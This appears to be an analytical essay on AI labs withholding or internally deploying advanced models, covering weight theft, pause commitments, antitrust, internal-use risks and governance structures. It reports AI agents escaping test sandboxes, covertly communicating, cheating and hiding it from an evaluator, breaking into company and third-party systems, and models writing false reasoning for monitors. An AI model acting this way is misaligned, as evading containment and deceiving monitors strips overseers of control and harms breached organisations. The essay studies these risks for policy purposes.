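Rivals can acquire some of a stronger model's ability at a fraction of the cost through distillation, which means training their own model on its outputs. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competitors. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. Chinese officials had defended distillation in July as a standard technique, according to Reuters. One American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Nobody has published an estimate of how many months distillation saves.

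A withheld model is much harder to distil, because outsiders can't collect its answers to train their own models. So although withholding gives rivals time to catch up, it also protects some of the developer's lead, which people who raise the argument about rivals usually overlook. The protection is weaker if the developer gives selected partners access, since outputs can leak from any of them. Rivals can also still learn that a capability is possible, and announcing a powerful model that nobody may use can show them what to aim for.

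A withheld model's weights are still worth stealing, and may be worth more to a thief than a released model's, because the thief can't buy access to the same ability. A thief can run the model without its monitors and access rules. Even if the developer keeps its own copy switched off, a stolen copy may be running without the developer's knowledge.

Security is not yet good enough to rule out theft by a capable government. When it rewrote its safety policy in February, Anthropic (2026) cited the research organisation RAND, which had judged that protection against the most capable attackers' top-priority operations was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that the company had already narrowed its security standard in May 2025, so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated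 insiders or employees working under pressure from a state. Anthropic reasoned that its models at the time were more likely to be misused through jailbreaks than through theft. This reasoning is weaker for a withheld AGI, because few people would have the access needed to jailbreak it and many governments would want it.

Suppose, in the worked example, that no rival is close, but that thieves have a 5% chance each month of taking the weights and would run the system at a risk of 30%. If the leader's own risk still halves every six months, the best plan is to wait about seven months and launch at a risk of 9%. The total risk, including the chance of theft during the wait, is about 15%. If better security halved the monthly chance of theft, the best wait would grow to more than 11 months, the leader would launch at a risk of about 5%, and the total risk would fall to 11%. Better security therefore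 makes a long wait safer, and a developer that plans to withhold a system should pay for it before the system is finished.

### Chatbots held back before ChatGPT

Google and Anthropic both had chatbots before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google announced LaMDA, a model built for conversation, in May 2021 but let outsiders use it only in limited tests. Two of its engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, wanted a public release and left to found Character.AI. Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of deploying it.

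Once a competitor had released ChatGPT, neither company withheld its own chatbot for long. Both released one in March 2023, less than four months later. Anthropic explained that the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. This is the mildest form of the argument about rivals, because it claims only that releasing Claude would no longer add much to what people could already use.

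These cases support the prediction that somebody else will release a similar system, but they don't show that waiting was useless. An earlier release by either company might have started the commercial race sooner. The cases are also weak evidence about an AGI. Google was worried about inaccurate answers and its reputation as well as safety, and nobody thought LaMDA could cause a catastrophe. A company that did fear a catastrophe would have a much stronger reason to keep withholding its system.

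### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew the promise to pause that it had made in 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the new version, Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It said that if one paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

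The new policy still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or greatly speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has "a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a similarly strong argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

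The first promise resembles the best strategy in the worked example, where the leader waits while it is confident of its lead. But it doesn't cover the case Amodei describes as normal, in which competitors are a few months behind and at least one may be less careful. In that case, Anthropic has not committed to delay, however dangerous its model is. It could still pause at its own discretion, as Anthropic (2026) made clearer in an April revision.

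Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point out that it had always contained an escape clause, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. In 2023, the clause applied only to an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. A later version allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if another developer was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent safeguards, though Anthropic would also have pressed the US government to act.

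Williams and Freund first disliked the change but came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic would probably not have kept. They note that the old rule gave the company a reason to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. The new rule requires regular reports on overall risk, including the risk from some models used only internally. They also see a drawback. An actual pause would have been a believable signal of danger because it would have hurt the company, and it might have pushed governments to act. If the company reports that the risk is unacceptable but carries on, the report will not have the same effect.

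Anthropic said its thresholds had also failed to persuade others because its models had come close to some of them without clearly crossing them. That was enough to justify extra safeguards inside the company but made a weak case for action by everyone else. The argument from competition is sound up to a point, but every company can make it, so each can wait for the others to become careful first.

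### The six-week delay

Nine months later, Anthropic did slow down alone. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Amodei said the company wanted time to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the decision. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that Amodei was prepared to extend the delay if necessary.

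Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in so close a race. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says their model probably understates the effect a little. The two judgements are compatible because the company starts one training run six weeks late, but its researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime and its competitors continue their work, so most of the progress is not lost.

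Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use each new frontier model for capabilities research for the first 14 days after training it. Lifland estimates that keeping to this rule throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, several times the effect of the pretraining delay. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, still found it hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thought slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison.

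The number of days a delay sets back capabilities is a poor measure of its value if it was meant to improve security. In the worked example, six weeks of safety work would cut the launch risk from 20% to about 17%, a useful gain even if no rival slowed down. Whether Anthropic's delay achieves anything similar is unknown, and outsiders can't easily check that it is real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining one set of models and needed its computers for the next stage of their training. Another replied that an insider would probably reveal it if the pause were a cover for racing ahead.

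Even with those doubts, the delay and OpenAI's decision to hold Astra back for several weeks both count against the claim that competition makes all unilateral restraint impossible. But each company gave up weeks of a lead of perhaps months, and both intended to continue. Nobody has yet tested whether a company would keep withholding a finished AGI after a rival had caught up.

### Promises to cooperate

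If no company wants to slow down alone, companies could agree to slow down together. OpenAI made an early promise of this kind in its 2018 charter. It would "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The charter suggests that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

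In the race model, this would help by reducing both the number of teams and their enmity. With enmity of 0.5 and public information, going from five teams to two cuts the risk of disaster from 45% to 23%. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a competitor is aligned with its values and close enough to AGI, and it has never publicly invoked the clause. The promise also applies only when somebody else is ahead, so it doesn't cover what OpenAI should do when its own president thinks the company has reached AGI.

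Employees of leading AI companies tried a different approach in July 2026 with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 of them eventually signed. It said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, because none existed, but it did not ask anyone to pause. One signatory warned that this would work only if governments did it internationally, and that a bad version could make things worse.

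In September, Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, to check its safety practices. Anthropic immediately committed to doing this. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

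The leaders of several of the largest companies backed the call within days, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). Sam Altman had told OpenAI's staff the same week that the company might coordinate a voluntary slowdown with its rivals, but that some of them could refuse, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

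The evaluators are the most useful part of the plan, because a company has little reason to keep a promise to slow down if it can't tell whether its competitors are keeping theirs. But in the race model, if evaluators publish how close each company is to the next breakthrough, the ones behind may take more risks. Evaluators could avoid this by confirming that a company is following agreed precautions without describing its progress. Armstrong and colleagues also note the opposite danger, that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust each other.

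### Antitrust law

Agreements among competitors to hold back their products are close to what antitrust law exists to prevent. American law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If car makers agreed to delay a better engine, for example, buyers would lose the benefit of competition. Amodei acknowledged in September that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

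On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. The difficulty for the subscribers is that companies may act alike without having agreed to. If Anthropic delays a model for its own reasons and OpenAI independently does the same, they have not necessarily broken the law. But if the companies did agree, good intentions may not protect them. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected the argument of an engineers' association that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

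The suit may discourage companies from talking to each other even if it fails. In November, most of the antitrust experts consulted by the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for companies to share safety research and incident reports, since doing so does not limit what anyone sells. It would be less reassuring to companies that wanted to agree not to launch an AGI before a set date.

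A company can avoid some of the legal risk by making a conditional promise publicly and on its own. Anthropic, for example, has promised to match competitors that have strong safety measures. If several companies independently published similar promises and let evaluators check them, each could slow down with some confidence that the others would too. A court might still treat coordinated announcements as an agreement, and the promises would not bind a company that made none. A law covering every developer would solve both problems within one country.

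China would remain outside any such arrangement among American companies. In September, Amodei hoped for an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, but in November he estimated that the American lead over China is usually no more than 6 to 12 months. He argues that the United States can restrain China's progress by other means and can still take reasonable precautions, and Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Tighter chip controls could lengthen the lead, but they would do little about weights already stolen.

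Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any lead the United States could expect. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and try to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Lifland would find out how China responds, which Bessent's objection takes as already known.

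## Using the system inside the company only

A developer that is afraid to release its AGI but also afraid of losing its lead can keep the system and use it internally. By November 2026, staff at the two leading American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, were arguing about this. In the Axios report *Scoop*, Mills (2026) wrote that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sold, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Mills drew on more than two dozen anonymous sources familiar with the debates but did not say what share of the staff agreed with them. Neither company's reply disputed that the models existed. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset*, Sam Altman had told TIME that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system it would call AGI by the end of 2026.

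### What the staff were debating

Some employees wanted to keep all future frontier models inside the companies. Others thought the companies could sell products built on such a model for business, science or mathematics, without giving customers the model itself. A third group wanted to stop training new models because researchers had found no technical way to control the most advanced ones.

Stopping training would do nothing about the models that worried the staff, which already existed. Narrow products, like Anthropic's scan for software flaws, would limit misuse and bring in money. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A company with bills that large can't easily leave its best model unsold for long unless it can profit from using the model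 itself.

Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models by the end of November, a partial move towards internal use, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

### What a withheld model can produce

Company staff can use the system for safety research, software repair and science, while criminals cannot send it requests. The company can record everything the copies do and stop them without breaking any customer contract.

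The clearest evidence of what internal use can produce comes from mathematics. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed and had been open for more than 150 years. Mills reports that an unreleased OpenAI model helped to solve hundreds of other problems. Anyone can now use these results without access to the models.

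A proof is unusually safe to take from a system that nobody fully trusts, because checking a proof is much easier than finding it, and a mathematician or a proof-checking program can do so without relying on the model's honesty. Most other work lacks this advantage. A new drug still has to go through trials, and a long computer program can contain a flaw that every reviewer misses. Advice on AI safety is even harder to check, because staff would be relying on the model in the area where they suspect it. Software repair falls somewhere in between, because maintainers can test a patch but someone has to do that work. OpenAI's unreleased system supplied a patch with each of the 948 Linux attacks it built in November.

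The mathematical results therefore show that a withheld model can benefit outsiders in mathematics, where doing so is easiest, but not that a company could safely hand over its safety research to the same model.

### Accidents can start inside

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing for hacking ability escaped their restricted environments. They communicated between test runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face. No person directed the individual steps, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues' account of a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up. OpenAI said that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and that for the test it had made them less likely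 to refuse hacking tasks.

OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. When the company wiped a message board the agents had been using, the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting. The public first heard of the break-in from Hugging Face, which had detected and contained it. OpenAI then traced it to its own models. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, outsiders would not have learned of the incident unless OpenAI told them.

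Other companies found similar behaviour. Meta reported an escape from a test environment, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, or about one test in 35,000. At that rate, a company running a million such sessions would have about 28 break-ins, although everyday work might produce fewer than hacking tests.

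Fortune (2026) reports that Redwood Research, a safety organisation OpenAI brought in, described the agents as seeking high scores rather than following a longer-term scheme. Anthropic said its model Mythos 5 had kept believing it was in a simulation even after it found evidence that it was connected to the live internet. These explanations are somewhat reassuring, because neither involves a model with a lasting plan to escape. But both companies traced the problem partly to reinforcement learning, which rewards high scores, and they still use it to train their most capable models.

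Supporters of internal use can reply that a company has to test every model before releasing it, so releasing models carries the same risk of accidents, plus the risk of misuse by customers. They can also point out that OpenAI corrected some of its mistakes. OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered most dangerous and had missed some runs in which models used tools. It then extended the monitoring and isolated its test environments more strictly, pausing some training while it did so.

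This is a good reply if staff run the model in isolation to study it. It is much weaker if they use the model for everyday work, which requires access to the company's code and computers, and often the internet. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Better monitoring may not be enough either. Mills's sources say the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false version of it for the monitors. The UN panel concluded that OpenAI's success in stopping this incident was no assurance that people could keep control of more capable systems.

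### Building the next model unseen

On 14 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had a model, "Model 2", stronger than any it sold. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used it "heavily", along with Mythos 5, for coding, agentic work and generating data, and that the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic described the improvement as noticeable but smaller than the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. It also said that it routinely trained exploratory models it did not intend to release.

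A company can therefore use a model it hasn't released to help build the next one. In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as they would have without AI's help. If a company moves at that speed and has also stopped releasing its best models, people who judge the state of AI by what is on sale will underestimate it more and more.

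Millions of people use a public model, and when they complain about its faults, the developer often fixes them. The public does not learn about faults in a model used only inside the company. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that governments cannot reliably learn which systems a company is running internally, what those systems can do, or whether staff follow the company's own safety rules. A risk that grows from one internal model to the next could become severe before anyone outside the company had a reason to ask about it.

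A company could use its AGI for other things and keep it away from the work of building a successor, but that line is hard to draw. Dario Amodei argues that it can't exclude all use of AI in AI development, since companies have for years used models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. He wants to prevent the extreme case, in which a model builds its successor, which builds another, without any human intervention or understanding. Other uses fall between these extremes. A tool that finds errors in a training run, for example, helps both people who want a safer model and people who want a stronger one. A company that promised to use its AGI only for safety research would have to decide which projects counted, and it would have a strong commercial reason to define safety research broadly.

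### Power for whoever holds the system

A company that keeps its AGI to itself can do far more intellectual work than its competitors, critics and regulators, who could use the system too if it were released. Amodei raised this danger in a January 2026 essay, while admitting that it was awkward for the head of an AI company to do so. After authoritarian governments, he wrote, "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves", because they control large data centres, know best how to use the models and are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes the passage.

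The most detailed research on the subject is *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar published in 2025. They note that anyone who wanted to seize power in the past needed help from many soldiers and officials, some of whom might refuse. AI that can do their work removes the need to persuade them. The dangers they describe include AI systems built to be loyal to an institution's leaders, systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access by a few people to abilities such as hacking, weapons design and strategic planning. Using a system only inside the company creates such exclusive access, even if the company's reason is safety.

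A company could also gain a great deal of power legally. It could use its AGI to trade in financial markets, enter one industry after another, or draft legislation faster than lawmakers' staff could read it.

One reply is that employees would notice an abuse and could refuse to take part or tell the public. Some already speak openly about the dangers of their companies' work, and some told Mills that they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety. But this check weakens as AI takes over more of the employees' work, because leaders then need fewer people to cooperate. Another reply is that rivals are usually only months behind, so no company would have an AGI to itself for long. That would limit any one company's advantage, but if the rivals also kept their systems internal, a handful of companies would still share the power among themselves.

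No company is known to have used a withheld model to seize power, so the concern rests on reasoning about what such a system would make possible. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing powerful capabilities with several independent parties, so that no small group has them alone. Sharing also raises the risk of misuse, because each added party could leak or abuse the system. Sharing with a few vetted institutions, including some that oversee the company, would be a reasonable compromise. Offering outsiders only narrow products would help less, because the company would still decide which tasks they could use the system for.

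### What outsiders can check

Companies have tried or proposed several safeguards for internal use, and outsiders can verify some of them much better than others.

The simplest safeguard is disclosure. Anthropic recommends that developers publish a safety report for each model they release and a broader risk report at least every six months, and that they tell the government about serious incidents soon after they happen. A company that released nothing would never have to publish a safety report, so the public would depend on the risk report. If the company moved as fast as OpenAI did in replacing Astra, it could train, use and replace an internal model before the next risk report was due.

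Outsiders can tell whether a risk report was published on time, but not whether it is complete. Anthropic's August report, which disclosed Model 2, was 186 pages long, according to Axios. A month later, Amodei conceded that in such reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

Outside evaluators who work inside the company can look for what a report omits. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and Amodei has since confirmed that the work has begun. OpenAI has promised to do the same. METR's finding that AI was nearly doubling Anthropic's rate of progress is an early sign that the arrangement is useful, since nobody outside could have measured this. But Rosenbacke and colleagues write that at most companies an outsider "can ask, warn or publish,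 but cannot stop anything". They would count evaluators as independent only if the company neither pays them nor has authority over them.

They also propose that each company publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check one. If the time to build kept shrinking while the time to check did not, outsiders would know that the checks were falling behind, even if they knew nothing about the models. A company could start publishing these numbers now without giving rivals any technical information. Someone with access would still have to confirm the numbers.

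Of these safeguards, only Anthropic's promise to keep each new frontier model out of capabilities research for 14 days directly limits what the company does with it. During the wait, the company can still test the model, and can apparently use it for safety research and other work. Amodei recommends a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days and says Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time.

A 14-day wait delays progress by less than 14 days, because the researchers carry on with the previous model in the meantime. The company loses only the extra speed that the new model would have given them. If research goes *k* times as fast with the new model as with the old one, a wait of *T* days sets the company back by:

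*T* · (1 − 1/*k*)

| Speed of research with the new model | Setback from a 14-day wait | Setback from a 60-day wait | Setback from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% faster | 1.3 days | 5.5 days | 8.2 days |
| 25% faster | 2.8 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |

The wait therefore has the greatest effect when a new model is a large improvement, which is also when the staff most need time to examine it. The delays add up over several models. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude will follow once AI is rapidly improving itself. If each made research 25% faster, six waits of 14 days would delay the last model by about 17 days.

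In Lifland's more detailed model, a 14-day rule delays the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A 60- to 90-day rule delays it by three and a half to five months, on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. These estimates are very uncertain, but by both this model and the simple formula, 14 days is too short to change much by itself. Lifland notes that the wait may still be useful as practice, because a company that has learned to keep a new model out of its research for two weeks could do so for three months if a law required it.

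Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it is keeping its promise of a 14-day wait. The public doesn't know when training ends, so it can't count the days. Anthropic also decides which models count as new frontier models and which research is aimed at capabilities, and the promise doesn't mention unfinished versions of a model still in training. METR could check most of this if it had the training dates and records of who used each model for what.

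### When internal use is restraint

Two companies could both truthfully say that their AGI was for internal use only. Suppose one runs a few isolated copies to study their behaviour, repair widely used software and work on problems whose answers outsiders can check. It keeps the copies away from the development of a successor and lets evaluators read the records. The other gives the system to every employee, connects it to the company's code and computers, and has it generate training data for the next model. The first company leaves most of the system's abilities unused. The second gives up only the income from customers, and it may gain more by using the system than it would have by selling it.

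Anthropic's use of Model 2 was closer to the second case. The company gave up little by not planning to release the model, because staff were already using it heavily for their most valuable work. Anthropic showed more restraint with another frontier model. It has postponed that model's full internal deployment, according to The Straits Times. The delay denied staff a tool that would probably have made them faster.

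A developer should therefore require the same evidence of safe behaviour before giving an AGI to its whole staff as before releasing it, and stronger evidence before letting the system work on a successor. In the formulas for how long to wait, a launch means putting the system into full use, which does not require customers. A company whose AGI is running throughout its offices and helping to design the next one has already launched it, even if its leaders believe they are still waiting.

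## Who inside the company should decide

An honest, careful and well-informed chief executive could still be wrong about whether to launch an AGI. If several companies have an AGI, the outcome depends on the most optimistic executive, because one mistaken launch is enough to cause the harm.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, gave this problem its name. Suppose that six developers have each built the same dangerous system, and that each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. All six judge correctly with probability 0.9^6, or 53%, so the chance that at least one releases the system is 47%. For *N* developers who each err with probability *p*, the chance is:

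1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With ten developers it rises to 65%, and with twenty to 88%.

Bostrom and colleagues assume that every developer wants the common good and is as likely to underestimate a project's value as to overestimate it. But the developer who overestimates it most is the one who acts, just as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who overvalued the goods.

A developer can correct for this by asking what it would mean to be the only one in favour. Suppose a system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and each developer judges correctly 90% of the time. A developer who judges it safe can be 90% confident that it is. If two others have independently judged the same system dangerous, that confidence should fall to 10%. Developers who reason this way largely escape the curse, so *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects to treating it as a flaw of all agents. In practice,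 rivals have different systems and may hold them back for commercial reasons, so their restraint is weaker evidence than the judgement of colleagues who have tested the same model.

Vetoes produce the opposite error. If six bodies can each block a release, and each independently objects to 10% of good releases, together they will block 47% of good releases. The table compares several rules, assuming every judge is wrong 10% of the time.

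| Rule | Chance of releasing a dangerous system | Chance of blocking a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| One judge decides alone | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of six can release | 47% | 0.0001% |
| Any one of six can block | 0.0001% | 47% |
| Four of six must approve | 0.13% | 1.6% |
| Any of these rules, if all six always make the same mistake | 10% | 10% |

A vote works very well when the judges' errors are independent. If all six judges rely on one test, and the model recognises that test, they may all be wrong at once. Shared errors make it less likely that a lone optimist releases the system, but they also make extra reviewers less useful. A committee that reads only the safety team's report therefore adds less protection than one reviewer who runs different tests.

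If six companies each need to shut down a dangerous AGI, and each has a 10% chance of thinking its own is safe, there is again a 47% chance that at least one keeps running. Inside one company, by contrast, anyone who can switch the system off can veto its use. If a thousand employees can do so, and each has a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm in a given month, the company should expect at least one false alarm in 63% of months. That is tolerable if an alarm only suspends the system for an hour, but not if it can delete the weights. A company should therefore let many people suspend an AGI, but require several to agree before anyone restarts or deletes it.

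*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* rejects the idea of such a curse. Bostrom and colleagues concede that lone dissenters have often done good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against it. But such cases are a better argument for protecting whistleblowers than for letting one executive launch an AGI. A company can answer a whistleblower's mistaken charge, but it may be impossible to reverse a launch.

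A vote of an AI company's employees would probably lean towards going ahead with AGI. Many people who think nobody should build it never apply for a job there, and others leave, as Jacob Coxon left Anthropic. Bostrom and colleagues warn more generally that a vote among those able to act can leave out people who never acquired the ability because they thought the project was a bad idea.

### Executives, safety teams and staff

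A chief executive can stop a system within minutes and is easy to hold responsible. But the chief executive has usually raised billions of dollars by promising that the system will succeed, and so is a poor choice to decide alone that it is safe.

The safety team knows more about the model but works for the executives. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees these decisions. Executives can also reorganise the team. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but that OpenAI says the team still exists.

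Ordinary engineers often see trouble first, but may not recognise it. On 27 June, weeks before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, its responders linked suspicious activity by its agents to a hacking evaluation and advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed its hacking evaluations three days later. These details come from a review by Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring. A right to stop work would not have helped on 27 June, because the people who might have used it saw no need to stop.

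Shareholders are the least suitable judges. They learn about a model late, if at all, and most bought their shares to make money.

### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI has the clearest published arrangement for overruling its executives. A nonprofit controls the business, which became a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) in October 2025. The nonprofit appoints and can remove the company's directors. The nonprofit's board has a Safety and Security Committee, whose powers OpenAI set out in an agreement with the California Attorney General (2025).

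The committee can halt a release even "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit" it. It needs this power because a model can be unfit for release for reasons that capability thresholds don't cover, as was the case with GPT-6.1. A contract also gives the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. On these questions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, not the shareholders' financial interests.

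The committee has used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for information had caused delays on many other occasions. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the testimony, welcomes it but notes that the public doesn't know when or why the committee intervened.

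The committee is less independent than its powers suggest. Fortune (2025) reported that Kolter sits only on the nonprofit's board and may observe the company's board meetings. In September 2026 every other nonprofit director also sat on the company's board, so the rest of the committee had duties to both organizations. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI had promised to have a second nonprofit-only director within a year of the restructuring. After ten months it had not named one. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee's part-time members had any staff of their own. Without staff, they would have to judge a model largely on what the company chose to show them.

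OpenAI's executives have no stated power to overrule the committee. The nonprofit's board could presumably change the committee's authority, since the agreement requires it to notify the attorney general before any material change.

It is less clear whether the committee could order a shutdown. The agreement mentions halting a release, but that would not stop an AGI already running inside the company. The broader right of approval might cover a shutdown, but OpenAI has not published the contract or explained what it counts as a safety and security matter. It is also not publicly known whether the committee heard about the earlier escapes before the attack on Hugging Face.

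A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, adds to the uncertainty. OpenAI wrote it to comply with Californian and European rules, but Not For Private Gain says that the document leaves out the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for judging thresholds and safeguards, and applies mainly to models that OpenAI deploys externally. The stricter promises are in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI can change more easily.

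A decision to withhold a model can also start with staff rather than the committee. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 because of concerns its researchers had voiced, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

### The board that dismissed Altman

OpenAI's board had far more legal power in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist and a director, later testified that he had thought about concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year beforehand. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, following employee protests, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. More than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Most of the directors who had voted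 to dismiss Altman then lost their seats.

The employees' letter said the directors had told management that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That could be true for a nonprofit whose purpose is to make AGI safe, but the directors could not act on it once nearly all the employees were ready to do the same work somewhere else.

The dispute was about whether Altman had been candid with the board, and the directors gave the public very little explanation, so it doesn't show that staff would resist a shutdown if they had seen evidence of danger. In the debates of November 2026, many employees wanted their companies to hold models back. Still, a board planning to switch off an AGI should show staff its reasons beforehand, or at least within hours, and should know whether another company holds a copy of the weights. In 2023 Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's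 technology and offered its staff jobs.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders have 50.1% of the vote through a single share held by their holding company. They keep that vote even if they give away 80% of their equity, as each has pledged to do, and lose it only when fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days. Fortune described this arrangement in October 2026, when Anthropic filed to go public.

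Neither the trust nor the founders' share gives its holders direct power to withhold or shut down a model. If the trustees thought a model too dangerous, they would have to persuade or replace the directors they had elected, and the directors would then have to overrule the chief executive, which might take weeks. The trust is better suited to ensuring that the board includes people willing to say no. Its power has no end date, though it can be amended.

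Management makes the day-to-day decisions. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide whether safeguards were sufficient, and required them to inform the board and the trust before a release. Anthropic has since held back several models, and Amodei announced the latest delay personally. Outsiders can't tell from this whether the board would have stopped a launch that Amodei wanted.

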